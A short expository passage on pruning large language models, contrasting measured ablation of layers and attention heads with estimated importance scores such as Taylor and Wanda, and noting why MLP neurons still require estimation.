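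When there are few enough parts to test, a developer can measure the effect of removing each one instead of estimating it, as Hinostroza and colleagues did with layers. Their ranking also beat Taylor scores for pruning aimed at a single task. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) disables attention heads one at a time on a few reasoning problems, then uses the measured losses to decide which weights to prune. This method beat Wanda in most tests with 10% to 20% of the weights removed, but its coarser treatment of the MLPs limited it at 50%. A Llama model with 8 billion weights has 32 layers but hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons, so developers still have to estimate the effect of removing each neuron.
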